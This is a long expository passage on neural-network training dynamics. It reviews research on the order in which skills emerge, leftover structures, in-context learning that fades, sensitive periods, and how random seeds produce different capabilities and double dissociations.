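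### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose an account meant to cover language models as well. They suppose that prediction depends on many discrete skills, which they call *quanta*, and that a model either has a given skill or doesn't. Some skills reduce the loss more than others because more predictions use them, and a well-trained model learns the most useful first. If the kth most common skill helps with a share pₖ of predictions, they assume that

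pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. If the time to learn a skill is proportional to 1/pₖ and α = 0.4, the tenth skill takes about 25 times as long as the first. Adding up the predictions that still need a missing skill gives a loss that falls smoothly, in proportion to n^−α after n skills, although each skill arrives all at once.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of a hundred, was odd or even. Although the average loss fell smoothly, the loss on each subtask typically stayed flat and then dropped. Networks with more units or more data learned more of the subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

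The evidence from language models is weaker. Most next-token predictions improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these predictions depend on several quanta, but they acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an "indivisible computational module", so their account assumes modules that the deep linear network does not need. But it predicts the order of learning from the skills' frequencies alone, so a correct prediction would not confirm that the modules exist. They also looked for quanta by grouping a small model's predictions according to which weight changes would improve them. One group contained predictions that continue a sequence of numbers. This shows that similar predictions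 depend on similar weights, but not that removing those weights would leave other skills unharmed.

Frequency can't be the only influence on order, because some skills are harder than others. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add the difficulty of a skill given what the network already knows:

time to learn ∝ conditional complexity / demand

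A network that has learned to square a number should find it easier to learn the eighth power, which is three squarings in a row. Demand for a skill is the share of examples that need it. When Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 equally complex tasks, it generally learned the more frequent ones first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

They then gave a network pairs of tasks in which the "child" task combined the answer to the "parent" task with a further calculation. When child questions were 1.1 times as common as parent questions, the network learned the parent tasks first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the child tasks first. The tasks had not changed, so the mix of data reversed the order, as it did in Bullinaria's damaged networks. The experiment used only three random seeds and an artificial task, but it suggests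 why some composite skills emerged before their components in language models. A network may learn a common combination without first learning its parts.

The exact relation between frequency and time is also in dispute. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) shares the assumption that skills are discrete, but finds that the quantisation account usually predicts that loss falls more slowly over training than published results show. Its alternative, the Domino model, seems to fit those results better.

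More training may not help with rare skills if it only repeats the same text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the quantisation account to this case, assuming that a model needs a minimum number of different examples to learn each skill. Under that assumption, a gap can remain until developers add new data, however long they train the model, even if its architecture could close the gap.

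### Simple statistics before complex ones

Networks may also learn some regularities first because those regularities are simpler. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposes this for image classifiers. Early in training, they rely on averages, such as the typical brightness of each pixel in pictures of a given class. They then use how pairs of pixels vary together, and later the relationships among three or more. A task like Michaud and colleagues' three-bit puzzle should therefore be slow to learn, because no single bit or pair of bits helps predict the answer.

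*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tests the idea by editing images from one class so that their simple statistics match those of another. Early in training, networks assigned the edited images to the other class. They also did well on artificial data that matched the training set only in simple statistics, but lost this ability later. A network can get worse at one test while it improves at its main task, as the linear network did with salmon. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same progression in networks that generate images by removing noise, so the progression is not specific to classification.

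Biderman and colleagues point out that networks may learn frequent patterns first, rather than simple ones. If simple patterns are also the most common in natural data, both explanations predict the same order. Minniti and colleagues could separate the two explanations only because they controlled both the frequency and the complexity of their tasks, which is hard to do with ordinary text.

A network that learns simple statistics early could still contain modules. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence from Chang and Bergen that, early in training, language models form a subnetwork that predicts each token from the one before it. This early stage of learning seems to have its own recognisable part of the network.

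### When attention learns later than the output layer

Different parts of an architecture can also learn at different speeds while serving the same skill. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, trained a very small transformer to detect whether a string contains a particular symbol. It has one attention head, which decides how much weight each symbol in the string receives, and an output layer:

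output = Σ βᵢγᵢ − 1, summed over the symbols i

Here γᵢ is the share of attention on symbol i and βᵢ is that symbol's output weight. The output should be +1 if the target is present and −1 if it is absent. The ideal solution sets β to 2 for the target and 0 for every other symbol, and puts nearly all the attention on the target whenever it appears. Both are necessary. If the target appears once among ten symbols and attention is uniform, even the ideal output weights give 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, which is close to the −1 for an absent target.

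At the start, the output layer can learn from uniform attention, because the target receives some attention only in strings that contain it. But while the output weights βᵢ are all the same, shifting attention from one symbol to another leaves the output unchanged, so gradient descent doesn't change the attention. With 50 possible symbols, attention began to favour the target noticeably only at step 31 and came close to its final state at step 127, after the output weights had started to separate.

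Han and Ghoshdastidar also trained the two parts in different orders. The table gives the average accuracy over 50 random seeds on this task and on a harder one, in which the string must contain two target symbols.

| Training order | One target | Two targets |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts together | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Output layer only | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Attention, then output layer | 0.76 | 0.91 |
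| Output layer, then attention, then output layer | 1.00 | 0.93 |

For one target, the last order provably succeeds, while a single attention step followed by any amount of output training provably fails for at least one choice of target. The architecture is the same within each column, so it can't explain the failures. The attention and output parts also aren't modules for different skills, since detecting the symbol requires both.

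The results for two targets limit how far this extends to larger models. The two-target task needs more than one head, and Han and Ghoshdastidar used four. With four heads, attention alone did about as well as the three-phase order, possibly because the random starting weights of some heads already favoured one of the targets. They expect the order of learning to matter most in narrow, shallow transformers, whereas large language models have many layers with many heads in each.

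## What a final checkpoint hides about its training

As the narrow and wide linear networks illustrated, a checkpoint shows what a model can do at one moment, but not how it got there or what it would have learned next. Some interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, think this undermines much of the work on finished models.

Naomi Saphra named this problem in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. The term means studying a model's final state while ignoring how it developed. She compares this to an old European belief that birds feeding a cuckoo chick in their nest were being hospitable. People had observed the feeding correctly, but only the evolution of the cuckoo's habits shows that the birds were being tricked.

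A structure in a finished network can mislead in the same way. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it served a purpose early in training and no longer does, or it may be a side effect that never had a purpose. A structure may also form only after another has, or only if another doesn't. In Saphra's example, a model given the sentence "My uncle drove me to a football match" may represent "football" and "match" as more alike than "football" and "uncle". This may be because the model groups words by sentence structure, or because "football" and "match" often occur together. She thinks the course of training supports the first explanation, because models learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases.

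Biderman and colleagues extend the criticism to the whole field. Most circuit studies examine one model, often at one checkpoint, and explain what it computes but not why it came to compute it. Their position paper cites two popular methods that gave plausible results even on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Sparse autoencoders split a network's activity into a list of features, and saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that most affect the answer.

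Han and colleagues found specialised neurons in six language models and showed that replacing their activity changed the models' answers. That doesn't explain why the neurons formed. Questions like this belong to developmental interpretability, the study of how models learn, which Barez and colleagues list as one of six orientations in the field.

### Neurons left over from early training

Image classifiers often contain class-selective neurons, which respond much more to one category of picture than to the others. Researchers measure this with an index:

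SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activity for its favourite category and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to everything and 1 if it responds to only one category. Neurons with a high index look like small modules, and many researchers have used them to explain how a network recognises things.

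Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need them. Most earlier studies had ablated single neurons in finished networks, which can mislead in two ways. The rest of the network learned to work with the neuron present, so removing it may do harm even if a network trained without it would manage well. And if several neurons do the same job, removing one may have no effect although the job is essential. Leavitt and Morcos changed the training instead, by adding a term to the loss:

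loss = classification loss − α × average SI

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. In one network, discouraging selectivity raised accuracy on new images by more than 2 per cent. In another, average selectivity could fall to two-fifths of its usual level with no loss of accuracy, and to about a twentieth with a loss of around 2 per cent. The selective neurons that seemed to explain the networks' success were therefore largely unnecessary for it. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

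That leaves the question of why class-selective neurons form at all. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked them in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, over 90 epochs, or passes through the training data. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell in the early and middle layers and settled at a lower level, but it stayed high in the last layers.

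Ranadive and colleagues found that ablating the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers generally did more harm during the first epochs than later. They also trained networks with a penalty on selectivity in those layers. Networks penalised from epoch 0 ended up much less accurate, while those penalised from epoch 1 or later did almost as well as networks with no penalty. The researchers conclude that the selective neurons in these layers of a finished network are left over from a brief early phase in which the network needed them.

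The two studies seem to conflict, since Leavitt and Morcos also discouraged selectivity from the start and often did no harm. The difference is probably due to the strength of the penalty. Ranadive and colleagues also saw little difference with α = −1, and their main result comes from α = −20. A network that guesses among the 1,000 ImageNet categories has a classification loss of about 6.9. At α = −20, an average selectivity of 0.3 adds another 6 to the loss. The penalty may therefore have harmed learning in the first epoch by competing with the task, regardless of what the selective neurons were doing. Applying an equally strong penalty to some unimportant property of the neurons would help show whether the harm came from reducing selectivity or from the strength of the penalty.

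Not all class-selective neurons are leftovers. Throughout training, ablating those in the last layers did more harm than ablating random neurons, as one would expect in layers that produce the network's output. Class selectivity can therefore indicate a working part in the last layers and a probable leftover elsewhere in the same network.

### In-context learning that disappears

A model can also gain a whole skill during training and later lose it. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight examples always showed the same character as the ninth, and each character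 kept its label throughout training, so a network could either find the answer in the examples or memorise it.

To test for in-context learning, Singh and colleagues gave familiar characters new labels, 0 or 1, chosen at random for each sequence. Memorised labels were therefore useless, and guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Accuracy on this test rose and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings did not show the decline because training stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million steps.

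A researcher who had only the last checkpoint would find a network that can't learn from examples in its input, and might blame the architecture. But an earlier checkpoint from the same run could do it, so the architecture is capable of it. Making the network deeper did not consistently preserve the skill, but a moderate penalty on large weights did, at least for the length of the training runs. Training on more kinds of character slowed the decline.

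In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked inside a smaller version with two layers of attention heads. They found that by the end of training, the network remembers which label belongs to a character but can give that label only if it appears among the examples, so it doesn't rely on memory alone.

One test distinguishes the two strategies. Suppose that character X had label 24 throughout training and Y had label 25. The test swaps the labels, pairing X with 25 and Y with 24, and the network must then label X. In-context learning gives 25, and the later strategy gives 24. Early in training the networks mostly gave the in-context answer, and by the end they always gave the other one. The early and late checkpoints therefore form a double dissociation that meets Shallice's stricter condition.

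In-context learning uses the two-step circuit described at the start, in which a first-layer head records what came before each item and a second-layer head uses this to find the right label. The two strategies largely share the second layer, which hardly changed when the strategy did. Singh and colleagues replaced the second layers of checkpoints from throughout the run with the one from the end of training. Checkpoints from after the first phase of training behaved almost as they had before the replacement. The first-layer heads did change, from attending to the previous item to attending to their own position.

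This is a harder case for interpretability than a leftover neuron, because the old part is still in use. Someone who found these second-layer heads in the finished network might infer in-context learning, which the heads no longer support. Ablation would show that the network needs its first layer. Blocking the first layer's influence on where the second layer attends reduced accuracy from 98.7 to 57.5 per cent, and blocking its influence on what the second layer copies reduced it to 59.3, where guessing gives 50. Yet a single-layer network can learn the final strategy. The finished network therefore depends on a connection that the task doesn't require, probably because both strategies developed around the same second layer.

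The outcome also depended on the data. In-context learning persisted when the matching example was the same image as the one to label. Neither study tested large language models, which can learn from their context and also recall what they have memorised. Ordinary text contains many rare words, and in the 2023 experiments a moderately uneven mix of common and rare characters delayed the rise and fall of in-context learning. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that language models rely less on the heads of this circuit for a task once they have memorised it. This is a milder version of the same change and is not evidence that the general skill disappears.

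### Changing when a structure forms

Watching a structure appear before a skill doesn't show that the skill needs it, so in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues intervened in training. They studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. One head might link "ugly" to "nests", for example, and another "builds" to its object. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

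In ordinary training, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the beginning of this drop, and accuracy on BLiMP, the test of grammatical contrasts, improved soon after. The order was the same for three random seeds. To change it, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ γ(i, j), summed over grammatically connected words i and j

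Here γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between words i and j. A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and each model was briefly trained on them before being tested.

| Attention structure | Prediction loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
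|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure lowered the grammar score and removed its sudden rise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, but that is too strong. Guessing scores 0.50 on BLiMP, so the suppressed models kept about 70 per cent of the usual advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues also say that the model eventually represents some of these abilities in other ways. Suppression also makes it harder for any head to pass information to a word from its grammatical neighbours, so some of the loss may come from the missing information rather than the missing specialisation.

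Encouraging the structure had not improved grammatical ability by the end of training, and it harmed everything else. Across seeds, models with more of the structure also weren't more capable. Predicting a finished BERT's grammatical ability from how much of the structure it has would therefore often give the wrong answer, even though preventing the structure reduces that ability.

The last row supports the idea that early structures compete. Under suppression, the loss dropped suddenly at about 6,000 steps, which suggests that the model had found another strategy, one that depends less on which words are near the missing one. Chen and colleagues think a short delay lets the model benefit from this strategy before the attention structure takes over. But the benefit is small, and it was no longer significant after longer training. They also chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss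 of the durations they tried, and picking the best of several results favours a lucky one.

Saphra also worked on this experiment, and Matthew Leavitt worked on it and on both studies of class-selective neurons, so much of the best evidence for the developmental view comes from a small group of researchers. Independent replications would be useful, though this overlap is no reason to doubt the group's measurements.

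### The same behaviour after different training

Researchers often test interpretability methods on model organisms, which are language models deliberately given an odd behaviour that a good method should be able to discover. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether a method's success depends on how the model acquired the behaviour. They made 61 model organisms from two base models with about a billion parameters each. One group had learned false facts about baking cakes, another favoured Italian food, and a third mentioned submarines whenever the subject was military.

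They instilled each behaviour in seven ways. Three methods trained a finished model further, one on sample conversations, one on documents that mention the behaviour indirectly, and one on pairs of better and worse answers. Three more repeated these with unrelated text mixed in. The seventh put the behaviour into the data of one of the original training stages, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident. They adjusted the training so that models in the same group showed the behaviour about equally often, almost always within six percentage points of the model from the seventh method.

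The models still differed greatly in how easily interpretability methods could find the behaviour. One such method, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. With this method and one other, the models from the seventh kind of training were almost always the hardest or second hardest to read. The order of the other kinds of training varied with the behaviour and the base model.

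Szablewski and colleagues then trained 96 more models on the outputs of earlier ones. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1 per cent of the time in the original models and 16.3 per cent of the time in the new ones. Among the new models, the rate was only 5.6 per cent when the original model had learned from pairs of answers. One possible explanation is that the usual training texts are written in an unnatural style, which leaves traces that a method can detect, and that a model trained on another's ordinary answers does not pick up those traces.

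Changing the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the gaps aren't just noise. However, only the cake models were tested this way, and they were already hard to read, so their scores had little room to vary.

These results support one part of the developmental view. Models with the same behaviour can differ internally because of their training, and a test of their behaviour would miss the difference. But the training left traces in the final weights, so the final checkpoint did not hide it completely. The study also doesn't show that the models produced the behaviour by different mechanisms. A low score means that a method failed to find the behaviour, which may be the method's fault. If a search for modules succeeds in one model and fails in another, the two may still be organised alike.

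### Can a gap made by training become permanent?

More training might restore a skill that has faded or produce one that develops late. A sensitive period would be more serious, because later training would not undo its effects. Achille and colleagues reported such periods in image classifiers in 2018. They trained networks on blurred pictures, then on sharp ones. If the blurred phase lasted too long, the networks never caught up with those that had seen sharp pictures from the start. Showing the early pictures upside down did no lasting harm. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that a network must learn some patterns early or not at all.

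Kleinman and colleagues later found sensitive periods in deep linear networks too, and linked them to competition between sources of information. The growth law from the last section makes it possible to work through a simple case. Suppose that two inputs carry the same information, as two eyes largely do. Each has its own pair of layers, and the network adds up their outputs. If a and b are the strengths that the two pathways have learned, then

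τ da/dt = 2a(s − a − b)

τ db/dt = 2b(s − a − b)

Both pathways learn from the same remaining error, s − a − b. While both inputs are present, a and b grow at the same relative rate, so their ratio stays constant. If the second input is missing at first, only a grows until that input returns, and the ratio then stays at the value it has reached. In the table, s = 1 and both pathways start at 0.01.

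| Second input missing until | Strength of the first pathway by then | Final share of the second pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Never missing | 0.01 | 50% |
| 1.2τ | 0.10 | 9% |
| 2.3τ | 0.50 | 2% |
| 4.6τ | 0.99 | 1% |

After the first input returns, the network performs its task perfectly, so ordinary training has no error left to learn from and will not strengthen the second pathway. The gap appears only when someone tests the second input alone. It is permanent only under ordinary training, because the architecture can support the skill. If training continued with the first input covered, the error would return and the second pathway would grow.

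The evidence from larger networks is mixed. In the BERT experiment, suppressing the attention structure for a long time prevented it from appearing suddenly, even after the penalty ended. The turning point came at about the time the rival strategy emerged, and lifting the penalty while that strategy was emerging produced the worst models. By contrast, Ranadive and colleagues found that a classifier recovered when they lifted their penalty after the first few epochs, although it took more than 20 further epochs. Chen and colleagues analysed no checkpoint beyond 300,000 steps, so they could have missed a very slow recovery.

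A series of checkpoints can help distinguish a stuck run from a slow one. Saphra describes such a check in The Gradient. Her co-authors had found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. One cluster might have been an earlier stage on the way to the other. The checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

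Language learning provides a counterexample to the idea that sensitive periods are inevitable. People usually find a second language harder to learn after childhood. In 2024, Constantinescu and colleagues tested whether language models do too, by varying when a model was first trained on its second language. Starting later did not make the second language harder to learn. They produced something like the human pattern only by adding a penalty partway through training that made the weights harder to change. The two-pathway network suggests why these results might differ from those for blurred pictures. A model trained only on English makes large errors on German text, so it still has plenty to learn from, unlike a network that already has a good enough solution.

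Some evidence suggests that long training makes models harder to adapt. Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that, after instruction tuning, a one-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2 per cent lower on several benchmarks than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change, so that further training disturbs more of what the model has already learned.

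Biderman and colleagues cite related results that don't all agree. For recognising hate speech, fine-tuning worked best from early checkpoints of the language model RoBERTa. Some researchers found that models memorise new text most readily about 10 to 20 per cent of the way through training, while others found that later checkpoints memorise more readily. How easily a model can still learn probably depends on what it has to learn. Its scores before fine-tuning would not show how easily it can learn, so two developers could start from checkpoints that score equally well, train them in the same way, and end up with a gap that came from the earlier training.

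### What a finished model can still reveal

In her essay in The Gradient, Saphra accepts that researchers can answer some questions from a finished model alone, such as which neurons respond to a property and what information the model contains. She also warns that watching training is not enough to establish a cause, because that takes an intervention. She proposes that researchers who analyse a final checkpoint repeat the analysis on several earlier ones.

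Some findings hold across checkpoints. According to Biderman and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that the high-level mechanisms for a task stayed consistent during training and across model sizes, while the particular neurons involved kept changing. General claims about a circuit may therefore be safe if they rest on the steps it carries out rather than on which neurons it uses. This stability has limits, because when in-context learning faded, the strategy changed even though the second layer stayed the same.

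To find out whether a model relies on a component now, a developer has to test the current model, which ablation does and training history can't. For example, researchers had already ablated many class-selective neurons in finished networks and found that the networks did fine without them. Checkpoints were needed only to explain why the neurons were there. Ablation can therefore distinguish a useful structure from a useless one without the training history. History is needed to tell a leftover from an accident, and to explain why a network depends on a part that its task doesn't require.

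The developmental view is particularly useful for capability gaps, though, because a finished model that lacks a skill may contain nothing for researchers to ablate. In the small transformers that lost their in-context learning, researchers examining only the final checkpoint would find the second-layer heads of the old circuit being used for a different strategy, and no sign that the network had ever been able to learn in context.

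## Training runs that differ only in their random seed

A checkpoint series follows one run, so it can't show whether a second run would have gone the same way. To find out, researchers train the same architecture again on the same data with the same procedure, changing only the random seed. If one run learns a skill and another doesn't, the architecture is capable of the skill, and the gap can't come from the architecture alone.

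The architecture can still affect how often runs succeed, as it did with the XOR networks. With enough runs, researchers can measure each architecture's success rate instead of recording a single success or failure.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the effect of a new seed on the initial weights from its effect on the order of the data, using five runs of a 300-million-parameter language model for each comparison. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. Either change alone therefore produces most of the variation. A difference of 0.008 in the loss changes the typical probability of the correct token by less than 1 per cent, but particular skills can differ far more.

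### Success and failure in two clusters

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to count and to add, with 250 seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes out every whole number from one to the other. In the addition task, it writes the answer's digits in reverse order, with markers that help it line up the two numbers' digits. Training examples had lengths of up to 30 for counting and 35 for addition. The tests used lengths of 60 and 40, respectively, to see whether the models had learned a method that also works on longer problems.

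At many model sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low. Larger models were generally more likely to land in the high cluster, and the scores within that cluster also improved with size. The average score on addition therefore rose fairly smoothly as models grew, while the most common score jumped once more runs landed in the high cluster than in the low one.

Charts of performance against model size usually show one run per size, so they can hide variation between seeds. Zhao and colleagues drew such charts for the counting task by following one seed number across all the sizes. Seed 205 gave a nearly straight line and seed 93 gave a sudden jump. They picked these two as the most extreme examples. The same seed number produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different shapes, so each chart is in effect a series of separate draws. A jump appears when one draw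 comes from the low cluster of results and the next comes from the high one.

The clusters could have been an artefact of scoring, since an answer counted only if every digit was right. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous measure:

error = average over the test sequences of the largest loss on any token in the sequence

They used the largest loss rather than the average because one wrong digit in a long answer barely changes the average. The addition runs still formed two clusters on this measure. The failed counting runs were more spread out, but they formed a visible bump at the sizes where success and failure were most evenly mixed. So the all-or-nothing score had not created the clusters.

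It is harder to tell whether the failed runs were stuck or just slow. All the models had learned the training lengths by the end, but the failed ones may still have been improving, since the networks described by Barez and colleagues fitted their training examples long before they did well on new ones. Saved checkpoints from the failed runs, or longer training, would help show which.

### A minimum size, with chance above it

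One-layer models of every width were almost perfect at length 30, but all failed to count beyond their training lengths. With two layers and eight attention heads per layer, about three-quarters of the runs succeeded at length 60. In the addition task, high-scoring runs first appeared at three layers in networks with eight heads per layer, and at two heads per layer in networks with six layers.

Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for a task. No seed succeeds below it, and the outcome above it depends partly on chance. The one-layer results are good evidence for such a limit, but they don't prove it. If one run in a hundred could succeed, 250 runs would still all fail about 8 per cent of the time. Such rare success is a less likely explanation because the runs failed at every width.

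The thresholds for addition are less certain. An appendix lists two-layer networks among those with the most clearly divided results, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of three layers. Each extra head also made the network wider, so the two-head threshold may depend on width rather than the number of heads.

A researcher who trains one model per size will often overestimate the minimum size needed to succeed. If a tenth of three-layer runs succeed, nine in ten such researchers would see their three-layer model fail, and many would conclude that the model needs more layers. Zhao and colleagues found that the smallest size at which any run succeeded was usually well below the size at which most runs did.

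Enlarging a network can make training runs succeed less often. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer networks on the counting task, the share of successful runs first fell and then rose, while the successful runs kept getting better. Where the share fell, the wider networks could still learn to count, but fewer runs did. Someone who compared only one narrow and one wider model might therefore have wrongly concluded that the extra width damaged the ability to count.

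### Runs that learn different rules

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds for each setting. English speakers move the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the questions in the training data fitted both rules. The data also contained statements that the model only had to copy, and their structure could favour either rule.

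When 90 per cent of the copied statements favoured the English rule, most six-layer models scored 100 per cent on test sentences that separate the rules, but some scored 0 because they applied the simpler rule every time. A run that scored 100 and a run that scored 0 form a double dissociation between the rules, although they have the same architecture and training examples. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. The extra layers made it possible for models to apply a rule consistently, and the seed affected which rule they learned.

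### Resetting part of a larger model

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then continued training the whole model on mixtures of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. They trained the smaller model 80 times on each mixture, with different random replacement weights each time.

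| Share of MMLU in the training data | Scores of the 0.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All runs around or above 25% |

Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so a score near 0 means a model usually doesn't give a valid answer. The gap at 10 per cent therefore comes mainly from whether a run learned the format of the test. The gap is still real, but it is weak evidence that the runs differed in their knowledge. The clusters also appeared in the loss on the MMLU questions, where a statistical test rejected a single peak, but the loss on the training data had only one peak.

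At the same 10 per cent, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored near or above the guessing rate in every run. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size, but they also trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller model for only two. The extra training could account for part of the difference.

Resetting one layer differs from training from scratch, because all 80 runs inherited the same lower layers from a model that could already do the task. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that runs that share part of their training differ less than fully separate ones, and that the difference shrinks the later they branch off. Full retraining could therefore produce more variety than the Qwen experiment did. It could also produce less on this skill, because ordinary training doesn't damage a model and then limit the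 data it has to recover with.

### Skills that arrive at different times, or never

The main public resource for complete training runs is a collection of small models. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues released 45 new runs of the Pythia language models. Together with the five existing runs, these give ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run.

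Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used these runs to find out when a skill appears. In one task, the model saw a sequence of digits twice, the second time without its last digit, and had to supply that digit. The other tasks were completing a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence received something. They counted a skill as present when the model's most likely next token was correct.

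Runs of the same size learned to repeat the digits at very different times, and some of the smaller models had not learned to by the end of training. All ten runs learned to at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned earlier on average. When a run learned a skill, the probability of the correct answer usually rose abruptly between two neighbouring checkpoints.

Comparing these runs halfway through training would therefore not distinguish runs that learn the skill later from runs that still lack it at the end. Even the runs without the skill at the end might have learned it with more training, since every run stopped after 143,000 steps.

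Baherwani and colleagues then looked for what had changed when a skill appeared. An attention head combines a pattern of attention, S, with the information V at each position in the text:

head output = S × V

They took the first checkpoint that could do the task and the one just before it. While the earlier model processed the text, they replaced one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the later model, and left V and all the other weights as they were. They repeated this for each head, selected the 16 whose new patterns most increased the probability of the correct answer, and then replaced all 16 patterns at once. This recovered most of the performance that separated the two checkpoints. (They first excluded heads that had merely begun to attend more to the first token, whatever the text.)

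The attention patterns were often easy to recognise. For the repeated digits, one head attended to the previous token and another to the digit that the model had to copy, much like the two-head circuit described at the start. Before the skill appeared, both heads spread their attention almost evenly. The rest of the earlier model could evidently already use the right patterns, so the missing part was the patterns themselves.

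The result explains less about why one seed succeeds and another fails. Both checkpoints came from the same run, only about 2 billion tokens apart, and the experiment can't be done on a run that never learned the skill, because no later checkpoint has the skill to copy. Copying patterns from a successful run would be difficult, since heads start out interchangeable and there is no reason to expect a given head to take on the same function under a new seed. Baherwani and colleagues also used the same text to choose the heads and to measure their effect. Testing the chosen heads on new examples would guard against a lucky selection.

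Most of these tests used a single example, which makes the emergence times less dependable. All ten of the largest models repeated the digits correctly, but only seven solved every example in a wider set of copying tasks. In those seven, the most important heads for one example overlapped with those for another by 0.23 on average, compared with 0.05 for randomly selected heads. The average for individual runs ranged from 0.07 to 0.46. Runs that show the same skill may therefore differ in how much they use one mechanism across examples of that skill. Baherwani and colleagues note that their models are small and their tasks simple, and they leave open whether the same holds for more complex skills.

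### How often chance produces a double dissociation

If seeds decide which skills a model learns, they will sometimes produce opposite gaps. Suppose that a run has a 50 per cent chance of learning skill A and a 50 per cent chance of learning skill B, and that the two are independent. A quarter of runs will learn both, a quarter neither, a quarter only A and a quarter only B. Two runs can form a double dissociation in two ways, depending on which of them learns only A and which only B:

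2 × ¼ × ¼ = ⅛

Ten runs contain 45 pairs, so an opposite pair is very likely. The chance that none of the ten learns only A is (¾)¹⁰, and the same holds for B. Adding these counts the cases with neither kind of run twice, so the chance of finding at least one opposite pair is

1 − 2(¾)¹⁰ + (½)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A researcher with ten runs would find a double dissociation between two of them about 89 per cent of the time. The dissociation would meet Shallice's stricter condition, even though the runs have the same architecture and the calculation does not assume that either of the two contains separate modules.

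The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the skills are independent. In the next table, each skill still appears in half of all runs, but the correlation between the skills varies.

| Link between the skills | Runs that learn only A | Runs that learn only B | Opposite pair in two runs | Opposite pair in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always learned together | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Usually learned together | 10% | 10% | 2% | 41% |
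| Independent | 25% | 25% | 12.5% | 89% |
| Never learned together | 50% | 50% | 50% | 99.8% |

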